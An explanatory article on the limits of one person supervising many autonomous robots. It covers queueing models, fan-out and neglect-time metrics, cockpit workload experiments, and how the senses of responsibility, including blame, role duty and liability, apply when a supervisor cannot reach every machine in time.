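# How many autonomous systems one person can supervise, and what that limit means for responsibility

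## One supervisor, many machines

A supervisor gives a machine a task, lets it work on its own, and steps in when it gets into trouble. People supervise warehouse robots, drones, driverless taxis and software agents this way. Since each machine needs a person only now and then, one person can look after several. *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) puts lower costs first among the reasons for wanting this. But a supervisor with many machines will sometimes be busy with one while another does harm, so the number of machines per supervisor is a question of responsibility as well as engineering.

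Suppose one supervisor has ten robots in a warehouse. Each robot runs for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of her help before it can run for another 9. Each robot therefore needs 6 minutes of her help per hour, so ten robots fill her hour. An eleventh would bring the total to 66 minutes.

We can also get to ten by counting the robots a supervisor can help while one runs alone. In 9 minutes she can help nine others, at one minute each, and the robot she has just left makes ten. Researchers call this total the fan-out. The figures are round to keep the arithmetic easy, but they are not far from real ones. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory robot that needed its operator about every 12 to 15 minutes, mainly to load and remove material.

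One supervisor can handle ten robots without making any of them wait only if they call in perfect turn. Robot 1 calls at minute 0, robot 2 at minute 1, and so on up to robot 10 at minute 9. At minute 10 robot 1 calls again, just as the supervisor becomes free. If robot 1 instead runs for one minute longer than usual, the supervisor is idle from minute 10 to minute 11. Robots 1 and 2 then call together, and if she keeps to her usual order, robots 2 through 10 each wait a minute. She cannot make up the idle minute because her schedule has no spare time. Real running times vary on every round, so delays keep occurring.

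Ten machines per person can be a minimum or a maximum, depending on the aim. In *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023), one person works through a queue of robot arms to record demonstrations for training. The aim is to keep the person busy, so the fleet needs at least one more arm than the ratio of the person's working rate to a robot's. With the warehouse figures, that ratio is nine, so the fleet needs at least ten arms. A waiting arm loses only time, but where a waiting machine can injure somebody, ten is a generous upper limit.

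### The basic terms

The supervisor's work is called supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines it as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. A computer handles the moment-to-moment control, which the person adjusts from time to time.

Neglect time is how long the supervisor can leave a machine alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. In the warehouse it is 9 minutes. Somebody has to choose the acceptable level, so the same robot can have a longer neglect time in a job where slow work does no damage than in one where it does. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use neglect time as their measure of a robot's autonomy. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues,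 2005) uses a related term, neglect tolerance, to mean how well a machine keeps up its performance while nobody attends to it.

Interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to bring one machine back to acceptable performance, which is 1 minute in the example. Crandall and Cummings include the time she takes to understand the robot's situation, decide what to do, and enter the command. If she needs 30 seconds to work out where the robot is and why it stopped, that is half of the interaction time.

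Utilization is the share of working time in which the supervisor is busy with a machine. With five robots it is 50 percent, as long as none of them has to wait. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robot arm that handled test tubes needed 42 seconds of a person's time during 1,365 seconds of running by itself, so ten such arms would keep one person busy about 31 percent of the time. As *Reverse to Advance* notes, this average doesn't limit how many arms need help at once or how long they wait. It is also not sensible to aim for 100 percent utilization of a person. The design in *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) gives the operator a rest whenever utilization exceeds a threshold, on the assumption that people respond more slowly when they are far too busy or far too idle.

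Wait time is how long a machine that needs help goes without it. The two main causes are that the supervisor is busy with another machine or that she is free but fails to notice the problem. The difference matters a good deal for blame, but a log that records only when help arrived does not show which one occurred.

A machine's deadline is how long the supervisor has, from the moment it starts to need help, to prevent or undo the harm. That moment can come some time before an alarm sounds. A robot that has stopped in an empty aisle may have a deadline of hours, while one that is rolling towards a person may have a deadline of two seconds.

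### Operating, monitoring and answering requests

In *Automation*, Sheridan divides supervision into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. A ratio such as "one person to ten machines" does not specify which of these tasks the person does for all ten.

Someone who supervises many machines can hardly be operating them, if operating means continuous control. A machine that needs continuous control has a neglect time near zero, so it fully occupies at least one person. Crandall and Cummings observed in 2007 that most human-robot teams in use still needed several people for a single robot.

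Supervising ten robots may mean monitoring them, with the supervisor watching all ten for trouble herself. Monitoring takes attention even when nothing is wrong. If she looks at ten screens in turn for 6 seconds each, a round takes a minute, and if a robot fails just after she looks away, she won't notice for 54 seconds. Whenever she spends a minute helping one robot, she stops watching the other nine.

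Supervising may instead mean responding to requests. The machines detect their own problems and alert the supervisor, who is free between alerts. The warehouse arithmetic assumes this arrangement. It requires much less of her attention, but she learns only about failures that the machines can detect. In the interface that Crandall and Cummings built for their experiment, a warning appeared beside a robot's button in four situations, such as when the robot had reached its goal. If there was no warning, the system had rated the robot's progress as satisfactory, and the person had to check the robot to find out if that rating was wrong.

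An employer can therefore truthfully report one person per ten machines whether that person is watching all ten or waiting for an alert from any of them. The two jobs have different limits, and a failure she should catch while watching may be invisible to her while she waits for alerts.

### Four senses of responsibility

In the warehouse, robots 4 and 7 signal for help at the same moment, and each needs attention within 30 seconds. The supervisor turns to robot 4 at once and has it running again after a minute. By then robot 7 has crushed a worker's foot. Is she responsible for the injury, given that no one could have worked faster?

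The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart invented a story about a drunken sea captain to separate the meanings of "responsibility". In Johnson's retelling, in *Responsibility*, the captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard because that was his role. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship because he caused it. Courts then found him responsible, meaning liable. The captain himself held the winter storms responsible, which could only mean that they caused the loss. Hart's fourth sense was mental capacity, the ability to understand and control one's own behaviour. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, assume that the people they discuss have this capacity and list moral responsibility instead. Their list suits the supervisor better because her mental capacity is not in doubt.

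Causal responsibility means being a cause of what happened. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. An outcome can therefore have many causes. The fault in robot 7 is one. Nobody reaching it within 30 seconds is plausibly another, and so is somebody's decision to give one person ten robots. The test does not rank these causes or assign blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that she deserves blame.

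Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), on military teams of people and AI systems, puts it as a question: whose duty was it to do something about this? Porter and colleagues add criteria for judging whether a duty is reasonable to assign. It should be clear and suit the context. The person should be able to carry it out in practice, with the support she has, and it should not conflict with her other duties. They mention that expecting a driver to take over an automated car instantly fails in practice. The problem with the warehouse duties is harder to see, because each of the ten looks reasonable when checked alone. The supervisor can help robot 4 within 30 seconds, or robot 7 within 30 seconds, but she cannot do both when they call together.

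According to Porter and colleagues, a person is morally accountable, or deserves blame, for an outcome only if she was a cause of it, could in practice have chosen not to be, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another. The supervisor could probably foresee that two robots would someday call at once, but it is less clear that she could in practice have chosen not to be a cause of what followed.

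Legal liability is exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation, and its conditions depend on the branch of law. Crimes usually require a guilty state of mind as well as an act. Negligence is the main ground of civil claims in common-law countries such as England and the United States. To prove it, the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the duty covered. Other rules can make a person liable without being at fault. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer may owe compensation for a defect even if it took every precaution, and under vicarious liability, an employer pays for the wrongs of an employee. Porter and colleagues list causation among the necessary conditions of liability, while *What's my role?* (2024) points out that a person can be vicariously responsible without having contributed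 to the harm. These claims are compatible if the person who is liable need not be the one who caused the harm, as when an employer pays for harm an employee caused.

### "Ought" implies "can"

People often try to escape blame by saying they couldn't help it. This excuse relies on the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have acted differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives an argument for this principle based on the idea, often associated with Kant, that "ought" implies "can". Nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If a person deserves blame for an act, she ought not to have done it, and if she ought not to have done it, she could have refrained. So she deserves blame only if she could have refrained. The argument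 does not cover praise, but the question after an accident is usually about blame.

The supervisor failed to act, and the encyclopedia describes a similar case in which a lifeguard does not rescue a drowning swimmer. If the water was too dangerous for any rescue, the lifeguard is not to blame for failing to save the swimmer, though he may still be to blame for not calling for help. Likewise, the supervisor could not have reached robot 7 in time, but if there was a button that stopped every robot in the building, one can ask why she did not press it.

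"Could" is also ambiguous. A healthy driver stranded in the wilderness without a car can drive in the sense that he has the skill, but not in the sense that he has the opportunity. Likewise, the supervisor has the skill to help any of her ten robots, but at that moment she could not help robot 7 without abandoning robot 4. A training certificate proves that she has the skill but doesn't show whether she was able to use it then.

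Defenders of the principle also allow blame to be based on an earlier choice. A man who becomes violent when drunk may be unable to stop himself from throwing a punch, but he was able not to drink. A supervisor who had muted her alarms that morning could be blamed on the same grounds.

The principle has serious critics. Harry Frankfurt argued against it in 1969 with examples in which something blocks every alternative but plays no part in what the person does. In a well-known version, Jones votes as he pleases, unaware that a neurosurgeon has put a device in his brain that would have forced the same vote if he had wavered. Jones could not have voted otherwise, yet he seems responsible for his vote. The honest supervisor's case differs because her obstacle explains why robot 7 went without help. A lazier supervisor's case might be closer to Jones's. Suppose she was watching a film when robot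 7 called, and its deadline was too short for anyone to meet. She was neglectful, but her neglect did not change what happened to the worker's foot. Philosophers disagree about such cases. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza once held that failures differ from actions in that a person is responsible for failing to do something only if she could have done it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they later withdrew this contrast.

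The principle that "ought" implies "can" applies most directly to blame and to the duties of a role. It has no obvious bearing on what caused an injury, and strict liability can arise without fault. A supervisor who had too many machines to supervise might therefore be free of blame for an accident she helped to cause, while her employer owes compensation for it. A limit on one person's attention may thus affect each of the four senses of responsibility differently.

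## Queueing models of the human supervisor, 1950 to 1990

Real machines stop at random rather than in turn, a problem factories faced long before there were robots to supervise. In a weaving mill, one weaver looks after many looms. When a thread breaks, the loom stops until the weaver mends it. If a second loom stops in the meantime, it has to wait until the weaver has finished with the first. The textile industry calls this waiting time interference. It limits how many looms one weaver can run efficiently, and calculating it requires a count of how often the threads break, because the loom's design alone does not provide enough information.

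### One repairman and N machines

Mathematicians know this as the machine repair problem, or the machine interference problem. It is a queue in which a fixed number of machines are the customers and the repairman is the server. In the standard version, each machine runs for a random time that averages NT, then needs help for a random time that averages IT. Both times follow the exponential distribution, which is memoryless, so a robot that has run for 8 minutes is no more likely to stop in the next minute than one the supervisor has just restarted.

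Let a = 1/NT be the rate at which a running machine calls for help, and m = 1/IT the rate at which a busy supervisor finishes requests. In the warehouse, a is 1/9 per minute and m is 1 per minute. Let Pₖ be the share of time during which exactly k of the N machines are out of action, including the one she is helping. The other N − k are running, so new calls come at the rate (N − k)a. Over a long period, the number out of action must rise from k to k + 1 as often as it falls back again. Therefore

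Pₖ × (N − k) × a = Pₖ₊₁ × m

Each share follows from the one before it. P₁ is N(a/m) times P₀, P₂ is N(N − 1)(a/m)² times P₀, and in general Pₖ is N!/(N − k)! × (a/m)ᵏ times P₀. Since the shares must add up to 1,

P₀ = 1 / (sum from k = 0 to N of N!/(N − k)! × (a/m)ᵏ)

P₀ is the share of time in which the supervisor is idle, so her utilization is 1 − P₀ and she finishes X = m(1 − P₀) requests per minute. The wait comes from counting rounds. In one round a machine runs, waits and gets help, which takes NT + WT + IT on average. The N machines together complete N rounds in that time, so X = N/(NT + WT + IT), and

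WT = N/X − NT − IT

For ten robots the sum in the formula is 5.95, so the supervisor is idle 17 percent of the time and finishes 0.832 requests per minute. Dividing 10 by 0.832 gives a round of 12.0 minutes. On average, a robot spends 10 of those minutes running or being helped and the other 2.0 waiting.

| Robots | Utilization | Mean wait (minutes) | Robots running, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
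| 5 | 48% | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 64% | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 83% | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| 15 | 98% | 5.3 | 8.8 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 10.0 | 9.0 |

Simple arithmetic put utilization at 50 percent with five robots and 100 percent with ten. The model gives lower figures because a robot waiting for help cannot generate another call. The last column cannot exceed nine because the supervisor can restart at most one robot per minute, and each then runs for 9 minutes. An employer who doubles the fleet from ten to twenty gets only one and a half more running robots, and each stopped robot waits five times as long for the supervisor's attention.

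### Why waits climb so steeply

A backlog shrinks only while the supervisor finishes requests faster than new ones arrive. If requests take up 80 percent of her time, she can finish ten while eight arrive, so a backlog shrinks by two. At 99 percent, she has to finish a hundred to shorten it by one, and another cluster of requests will probably arrive in that time.

The effect is clearest in a fleet so large that the machines waiting for help do not affect the rate of new calls. The mean wait is then IT × U/(1 − U), where U is utilization. If help takes a minute, the wait is 4 minutes at 80 percent utilization, 9 at 90 percent, 19 at 95 percent and 99 at 99 percent.

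Waits grow more slowly in a small fleet, because a robot already in the queue cannot call again. In the warehouse, a sixth robot adds 12 seconds to the mean wait and an eleventh adds 30. By the twentieth, each new robot adds almost a minute, because the supervisor has practically no idle time left and the other robots must wait while she deals with it.

Help times in real work may vary less than the exponential distribution implies, but most of the waiting would remain even if they did not vary at all. If every request took exactly one minute and only the running times varied, the mean wait with ten robots would be about 1.5 minutes instead of 2.0. Joffe (1971), in *On the Productivity of Machines Tended by a Single Operator*, worked out a numerical procedure for repair times that follow an Erlang distribution, a family that ranges from the exponential to almost constant times. Joffe also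 found that approximations published by Cox in 1954 worked well, which is useful for anyone who has only rough data on how help times vary.

### Can a person attend to two things at once?

The queueing model assumes that a person attends to one thing at a time, as a repairman works on one machine at a time. This is less obvious for attention than for repair, but Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) argued for it in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*. The eyes cannot examine two distant dials at once. Even when no eye movement is needed, a person who gets two signals in close succession responds to the second up to 150 milliseconds late, as if it had to wait for the first.

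Some evidence contradicted the assumption that people attend to only one thing at a time. In 1887 Paulhan reported that he could recite one familiar poem while writing out another, with very little interference. The psychologist Donald Hebb thought people had exaggerated the unity of attention, since a driver can carry on an argument while driving. Senders and colleagues answered that rapid alternation is easy to mistake for doing two things at once. They concluded that queueing theory was a general method for analysing simultaneous demands and overload, though in 1966 they had tested only simpler theories of how often and how long people look at things.

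This dispute has limited bearing on the warehouse. The model requires only that the supervisor cannot diagnose and fix two stopped robots in the time one would take, so it can still apply if she can listen to an alarm while she types.

### Pilots and their instruments

Carbonell (1966), in *A Queueing Model of Many-Instrument Visual Sampling*, applied the idea to the pilot of a high-performance jet. Unlike a loom, which needs attention only when it has stopped, an instrument can need a look merely because the pilot has not checked it for a while. In the model, the pilot looks next at the instrument that is riskiest to leave unchecked, which is the one with the largest Cᵢ × Pᵢ/(1 − Pᵢ). Here Cᵢ is how serious it would be for instrument i to pass a danger threshold, and Pᵢ is the probability that it has done so unseen, which rises with the time since the last look. As Pᵢ approaches 1, this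 quantity grows without limit, so even an instrument with a low Cᵢ eventually gets a look.

In this model the server monitors, whereas in the repairman model he responds to requests. But both models have a single server, so working on one task delays all the others.

Carbonell, Ward and Senders (1968), in *A Queueing Model of Visual Sampling Experimental Validation*, compared the model with the eye movements of pilots in a Link trainer, a type of flight simulator. Senders, Carbonell and Ward (1969), *Human Visual Sampling Processes*, gives a fuller account. Three pilots flew manoeuvres that included a full turn and a landing approach. For each of seven stretches of flight, a computer simulated 240 looks of 0.4 seconds each. During the turn, one pilot gave 41.9 percent of his looks to the pitch and roll display and 25.4 percent to the altimeter, compared with 43.8 and 20.4 percent in the simulation.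 Over all pilots and manoeuvres, the model accounted for more than 95 percent of the variance and did better than a simpler model in which people sample each instrument at a rate set by how fast its signal changes.

That is an impressive fit, but the researchers had some room to adjust the model. They took the costs and thresholds from questionnaires, then changed some constants for particular pilots and phases of flight. One pilot had erased his costs for the landing and written in new ones. The new values gave distorted results, so the researchers used the erased ones, which were still legible. They suspected that thinking too hard about a habit makes people describe it less accurately. The comparison is decent evidence that pilots ration attention by risk, but it covered only each instrument's share of looks, so it does not test whether the model predicts the waits correctly.

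Senders and colleagues also considered what would happen once a machine took over the flying. They predicted that the pilot would behave more like a monitor and look less than when he flew by hand. If he still watched as closely, automation would reduce his manual work but not his visual work. A supervisor's capacity depends heavily on whether this prediction is right, because a robot that runs by itself for 9 minutes saves her no time if she feels obliged to watch it throughout.

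Schmidt applied queueing theory to air traffic control, treating the controller as the server and the tasks as the customers. His model predicts the controller's workload from the number, difficulty and priority of the tasks.

By 1976 this line of research had also taken up closed queueing networks, which have a fixed number of customers, such as the machines a repairman services. *A Queueing Model of Monitoring and Supervisory Behaviour* (Senders and Posner, 1976) cited a study of these networks.

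### Sharing the queue with a computer

An overloaded human server can get help from a second server, such as a computer. In 1976 William Rouse and his students at the University of Illinois were studying how a pilot and a computer might divide the work. Rouse's chapter *Adaptive Allocation of Decision Making Responsibility between Supervisor and Computer* appeared that year in a volume on supervisory control. *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems* (Rouse, Chu and colleagues, 1976) described the pilot and computer as two "very different and imperfect servers" that also communicate imperfectly.

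To study them, the group built a simulated cockpit on a computer screen. The participant flew along a mapped route with a joystick, or let an autopilot fly it, while watching a row of dials for subsystems such as fuel and hydraulics. A needle that pointed straight down signalled a fault. The participant then typed the dial's number and worked through a checklist to clear the fault.

The first experiment had no computer assistant. Walden presented the model for it in *A queueing model of pilot decision making in a multi-task flight management situation*. Faults waited longer when they came more often and when the participant also had to fly. The time to clear a fault once work on it had begun seemed not to depend on how many were coming in. This supports a basic assumption of the repairman model, that m stays the same whatever the load. But participants made more mistakes when faults came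 more often.

Chu and Rouse, in *Pilot Decision Making in a Computer-Aided Flight Management Situation*, then added the computer assistant and tested eight engineering students in sixteen runs under different workloads. Their model had six subsystems, faults that arrived at random, and two servers, the pilot and the computer. Flying took priority over everything else, so a participant who had to correct the course would interrupt a checklist and resume it later. The computer switched on when the number of waiting faults, weighted by importance, passed a threshold, and switched off when none remained. To calculate thresholds, the researchers assumed a pilot who was busy 70 percent of the time, a level that later research on overload also used.

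The researchers measured each delay from the start of a fault to the end of its repair, so the figures include both the wait and the repair. With the autopilot on, few faults and no assistant, the model predicted 9.73 seconds and the students averaged 9.71. The predictions were less accurate when the students flew by hand. With few faults, the model predicted 20.1 seconds and the measured delay was 23.6. With many faults, it predicted 32.9 seconds and the measured delay was 27.8. This was a stronger test than the one with the instruments because the model had to predict delays from measured values that the researchers did not adjust afterwards.

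The assistant helped most when the students were busiest. With many faults and manual flying, it cut the average delay from 27.8 seconds to 19.2. In other runs, the autopilot sometimes failed without warning and the student had to take over the flying. With many faults, the average delay in these runs was 15.5 seconds when the computer's threshold was fixed and 13.3 seconds when the computer could lower it during takeovers.

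In the manual runs with few faults and no assistant, the standard deviation of the wait was 23.5 seconds, almost as large as the mean, so some waits must have been far longer than others. If a fault has a deadline, the important measure is how often the wait exceeds it, which cannot be calculated from the mean alone.

Chu and Rouse (1979), in *Adaptive Allocation of Decisionmaking Responsibility between Human and Computer in Multitask Situations*, proposed that the computer accept responsibility when the person's workload becomes excessive and give it back when the load is acceptable again. Responsibility here means role responsibility. In their cockpit experiment, the pilot was to keep overall responsibility for the aircraft. Before the computer started on a fault, it flashed a symbol for up to four seconds so that he could handle the fault himself. He could intervene if he was looking,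 but the computer stepped in because he was busy, so the chance often came when he was least able to use it. The warning would therefore be weak grounds for blaming him if the computer then made a mistake.

### Several supervisors and one queue

If the second server is another supervisor rather than a computer, the two people can each take ten robots, or they can share all twenty and let whoever is free answer the next call. Sharing shortens waits because with separate fleets, one supervisor may sit idle while a robot waits for the other.

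The standard formula is Erlang C, which takes its name from A. K. Erlang, the founder of queueing theory. Let requests arrive at an average of λ per minute, so that A = λ × IT is the number of supervisors they would keep busy. With c supervisors, where c is larger than A, define

B = (Aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − A)

The chance that a request has to wait is C = B / (B + sum from k = 0 to c − 1 of Aᵏ/k!), and the mean wait is C × IT/(c − A).

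If one supervisor receives 0.8 one-minute requests per minute, the mean wait is 4.0 minutes. If two supervisors share a queue with 1.6 requests per minute, the mean wait is 1.8 minutes, and if five share a queue with 4 per minute, it is about 33 seconds. Each person is busy 80 percent of the time in all three cases, so the difference in waits can't be seen from utilization alone.

Erlang C assumes that calls arrive at the same rate however many machines are already waiting, which suits a very large fleet. For the warehouse, we use the earlier balance equation again, but with two supervisors finishing requests at the rate 2m when two or more robots are out of action. When two supervisors share twenty robots, a robot waits 1.4 minutes on average, compared with 2.0 minutes when each supervisor has her own ten. Sharing also raises the supervisors' utilization from 83 to 88 percent, because robots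 that wait less run more and therefore call more often.

This gain is easy to lose, because someone who looks after twenty robots may know each of them less well and need longer to understand what has gone wrong. If this raises the average time per request from 60 to 66 seconds, a robot is out of action for 3.0 minutes per round, including the time spent helping it, the same as with separate fleets.

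Sharing a queue also changes whose job it was to reach robot 7. The job would belong to a particular supervisor if each had a separate fleet, but in a shared queue it falls to the next supervisor who is free, and all of them may be busy when the accident happens.

### What the models left out

The repairman takes machines in the order they stop. Changing the order affects who waits but not the average wait if all requests are alike, though it matters a good deal if they differ. Suppose two robots call at once, one needing 10 seconds of help and the other 2 minutes. The average wait is 5 seconds if the supervisor takes the short job first and a minute if she takes the long one first. *Machine Repair as a Priority Waiting-Line Problem* treats this shortest-first rule mathematically for a single repair facility and a very large number of machines. The rule is good for output, but it can leave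 a robot with a long repair and a short deadline waiting too long.

People do not reliably follow either rule. Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria (2015), in *Discrete task switching in overload*, drew on 31 experiments to model how overloaded people decide whether to switch tasks or continue the current one. The pilot in Carbonell's model always chooses the instrument with the greatest risk. A real supervisor might keep working on one robot's problem because she has almost solved it, even though another robot has become more urgent.

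A constant m also implies that the supervisor works as fast in her eighth hour as in her first, and that she always gets the repair right. Mistakes became more common under heavier workloads in the cockpit experiments, and a robot that she restarts wrongly will soon return to the queue. Too little work also causes trouble. In Walden's experiment, false alarms were more frequent when faults were rare and the flying was easy.

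Finally, the repairman in the model always knows which machines have stopped. Chu and Rouse stated the corresponding assumption explicitly, writing that events "unequivocally present themselves". Suppose instead that whenever one of the ten warehouse robots needs help, it goes unnoticed for half a minute on average before it joins the queue. Its average total wait rises from 2.0 minutes to 2.4. The supervisor's utilization falls from 83 percent to 81, because robots she has not yet noticed give her nothing to do. An employer who looked only at her utilization would conclude that she could supervise more robots.

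## Neglect time and the fan-out equation, 2002 to 2005

A loom stops when a thread breaks, so a stopwatch is enough to measure the running and repair times that the repairman model needs. But a robot can keep moving without making progress, so someone has to decide when it began to need help. In the early 2000s, computer scientists at Brigham Young University in Utah tried to measure both times for robots and use them to calculate how many robots one person can handle.

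### The neglect curve

In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich described a neglect curve, which plots a robot's effectiveness at each moment against the time since its supervisor last attended to it. For a robot driving to a target, effectiveness might be the speed at which it gets closer. The curve slopes downwards, and the neglect time is how long it takes to fall to the lowest acceptable effectiveness.

A single robot rarely declines so smoothly. The robot in their example drives in a straight line until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits, so its curve is flat and then drops to zero. The slope appears only in the average over many trips, because the obstacles lie at different distances. A value of 50 percent on the average curve can therefore mean that half of the robots have stopped, even if none works at half speed.

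The neglect time therefore depends heavily on the choice of threshold. Suppose the running times of the warehouse robots vary as in the repairman model, with an average of 9 minutes. The share still running t minutes after the supervisor's last visit is e^(−t/9). A threshold of 50 percent gives a neglect time of 6.2 minutes, and a threshold of 90 percent gives 57 seconds. By 9 minutes, 63 percent of the robots have stopped. The 9-minute average is the right figure for a supervisor who waits for alerts, since it determines how often they come. If she has to check on the robots unprompted, she needs a threshold, and a strict one leaves her very little time between checks.

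A robot's effectiveness at a given moment can also be misleading. Olsen and Goodrich mention a robot that is rapidly approaching its target but driving into a dead end, which it will have to back out of.

The curve falls faster when the task is harder. In the world of trees and rocks, difficulty depends on the number of obstacles per unit of area, so a larger world with the same density leaves the curve unchanged. Goodrich, Crandall and Stimpson (2003), in *Neglect Tolerant Teaming*, measured such curves with 32 students, who each guided two simulated robots. After attending to one robot, a student had to leave it alone for up to 40 seconds while guiding the other robot or doing arithmetic. Performance fell with longer neglect and with a more complex world, although the data were noisy. When a student steered a robot by joystick, its performance fell to zero after about half a second of neglect,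 because the robot stopped when the student let go.

The evidence about complexity is weaker than the evidence about time. Goodrich and colleagues estimated complexity partly from how often the robot changed direction and speed, and they defined it as whatever features of the surroundings make performance decline. Under that definition, a decline in more complex surroundings is to be expected.

A long neglect time is not always a good sign, either. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next rock.

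### Attention demand, free time and fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich combined neglect time (NT) with what they called interaction effort (IE). In the simplest case this is just interaction time. They preferred "effort" because most of the work happens in the supervisor's head, where nobody can time it. The fraction of her time that one robot takes up is its attention demand:

attention demand = IE / (IE + NT)

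A warehouse robot needs 1 minute out of every 10, so its attention demand is 0.1. A car has a neglect time close to zero and an attention demand close to 1. Whatever remains is free time:

free time = 1 − attention demand

With one warehouse robot, the supervisor has 90 percent of her time free. If she spends it on more robots of the same kind, each takes another tenth, and she runs out after ten. Fan-out is therefore the inverse of attention demand:

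fan-out = 1 / attention demand = (IE + NT) / IE = NT/IE + 1

This is the earlier warehouse count of nine robots plus one.

Making a robot more autonomous does not always raise its fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that can reason over long periods but takes its instructions as statements in formal logic, which are slow to write. If new software let the warehouse robots run unattended for 18 minutes but lengthened each request to 3 minutes, fan-out would fall from ten to seven.

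The equations also work in reverse, which is useful because free time is easier to get at than effort. Solving for effort gives

IE = NT × (1 − free time) / free time

An experimenter can give the supervisor one robot and a second task, such as mental arithmetic, and measure how much of the second task she completes. If 90 percent of her time were free, the effort would be 9 × 0.1/0.9, or 1 minute. But the experimenter has only the supervisor's score on the second task, which rises with her free time but doesn't show what percentage of her time was free. The result can rank two interfaces for the same robot, but it doesn't give the effort in minutes.

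The derivation treats interaction effort as constant, but Olsen and Goodrich expected it to grow with the number of robots, since the supervisor has to find the robot that needs attention and remember what it was doing. If every robot adds even 3 seconds to each request, a request takes 81 seconds with seven robots and 84 with eight, and the equation allows seven robots instead of ten. Researchers were still revising the equation in 2025.

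### From neglect time to activity time

In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood described measuring neglect time in the obvious way, by leaving a simulated robot alone. They put the robot at a random place, gave it a random goal, and timed it until it arrived or stopped making progress. The times were much longer than the periods for which people actually left the robots alone, and the fan-out equation did not fit them.

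Videotapes showed why. When people saw a robot heading for a dead end, they redirected it before it got there. They also distrusted the robots' ability to get round small obstacles, so they set nearby goals they were sure the robots could reach. Olsen and Wood also had no good measure of how much a robot moved while the person was dealing with it.

They gave up on neglect time and measured activity time (AT), which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command. Their version of the equation is

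fan-out = AT / IT

Activity time is related to neglect time by

AT = O × IT + NT

where O, the overlap, is the fraction of the interaction time during which the robot is also active. A car moves for nearly all the time that someone is steering it, so O is about 1. Its neglect time is tiny, so AT is barely longer than IT and fan-out is about 1. A manufacturing robot does nothing while people set it up, so O is 0, but a day of setup may buy months of work.

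Substituting the second equation into the first gives fan-out = NT/IT + O. If O is 1, this is Olsen and Goodrich's formula, and the two versions never differ by more than one robot. The warehouse robots stand still while they get help, so O is 0 and the answer is nine instead of ten. Both numbers are right, because the supervisor has ten robots in her care but only nine are running at any moment while she helps the other one. Nine was also the maximum number of running robots in the repairman model.

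Activity time is easy to measure, but it no longer depends only on the robot. It also depends on how far the supervisor trusts the robot and whether she has time to intervene. In *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2007), Crandall and Cummings had twelve people use teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots to collect objects from a maze. They called their measure neglect time, but they timed it much as Olsen and Wood timed activity, stopping when the person intervened again or the robot reached its goal. It averaged 22 seconds in teams of two and 52 seconds in teams of eight, although the robots were the same.

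The formula NT/IT + 1 therefore gave different answers for the same people and robots, depending on team size. The estimate of fan-out was between two and three when measured with teams of two robots, and 4.32 with teams of eight. The best results came with four to six robots, so a trial with two would have underestimated how many the supervisors could handle. Neglect time was longer in the large teams, but a supervisor with eight robots may leave one alone for 52 seconds either because it is doing well or because she has no time to correct it.

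### Four parts of interaction time

Olsen and Wood divided interaction time into four parts:

- monitoring the robots and selecting the one that needs attention next
- switching context, which means recalling what that robot was doing and what its problems were
- solving the problem and planning what the robot should do
- expressing the command through the mouse or another device

Using ordinary desktop software mostly involves only planning and entering commands. Supervising several robots adds monitoring and context switching, and Olsen and Wood expected both to take longer as the team grew. The time spent on problem solving depends more on the robot, since a more intelligent one does some of the planning itself. In their experience, giving commands took up a small part of the total time when there were several robots. A faster way to enter commands would therefore save the supervisor little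 time, and probably wouldn't let her supervise many more robots.

### Finding the limit in a maze

Experimenters can also measure fan-out without either equation, by giving a person more and more robots and recording how well the team does. Performance should rise until the person's attention runs out, then level off or fall. The team size at which it levels off is the fan-out plateau. Finding it takes a lot of testing. If the plateau could lie anywhere between four and twelve robots, the experimenter has to test about eight team sizes, each with many people, on tasks that may take from 20 minutes to several hours.

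As a shortcut, Olsen and Wood gave each person far more robots than anyone could use and took the average number that were active as the fan-out. In the warehouse, this would mean giving the supervisor 20 robots and finding that about nine were running. The shortcut is reasonable when an idle robot does no work but causes no harm. It doesn't measure how long the other eleven robots waited or any harm the delay caused.

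A task can also have too little work for all the robots a person could supervise, which Olsen and Wood called task saturation. If there are only two targets to find, a third robot doesn't help, however good its supervisor is. In their early trials, all the robots started in one corner of the maze and got in one another's way, which lowered fan-out. Olsen and Wood fixed this by spreading the robots around the edge. Showing people the whole maze also made the task too easy, so in the main tests they hid each area until a robot had visited it.

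Some of the paid students did not try very hard, and the videotapes showed that they could have handled more robots. Olsen and Wood therefore had eight people race for prize money in the same room. Fan-out rose and became more uniform. Fan-out measured in a race is probably closer to a person's maximum than to what they could keep up through a working day.

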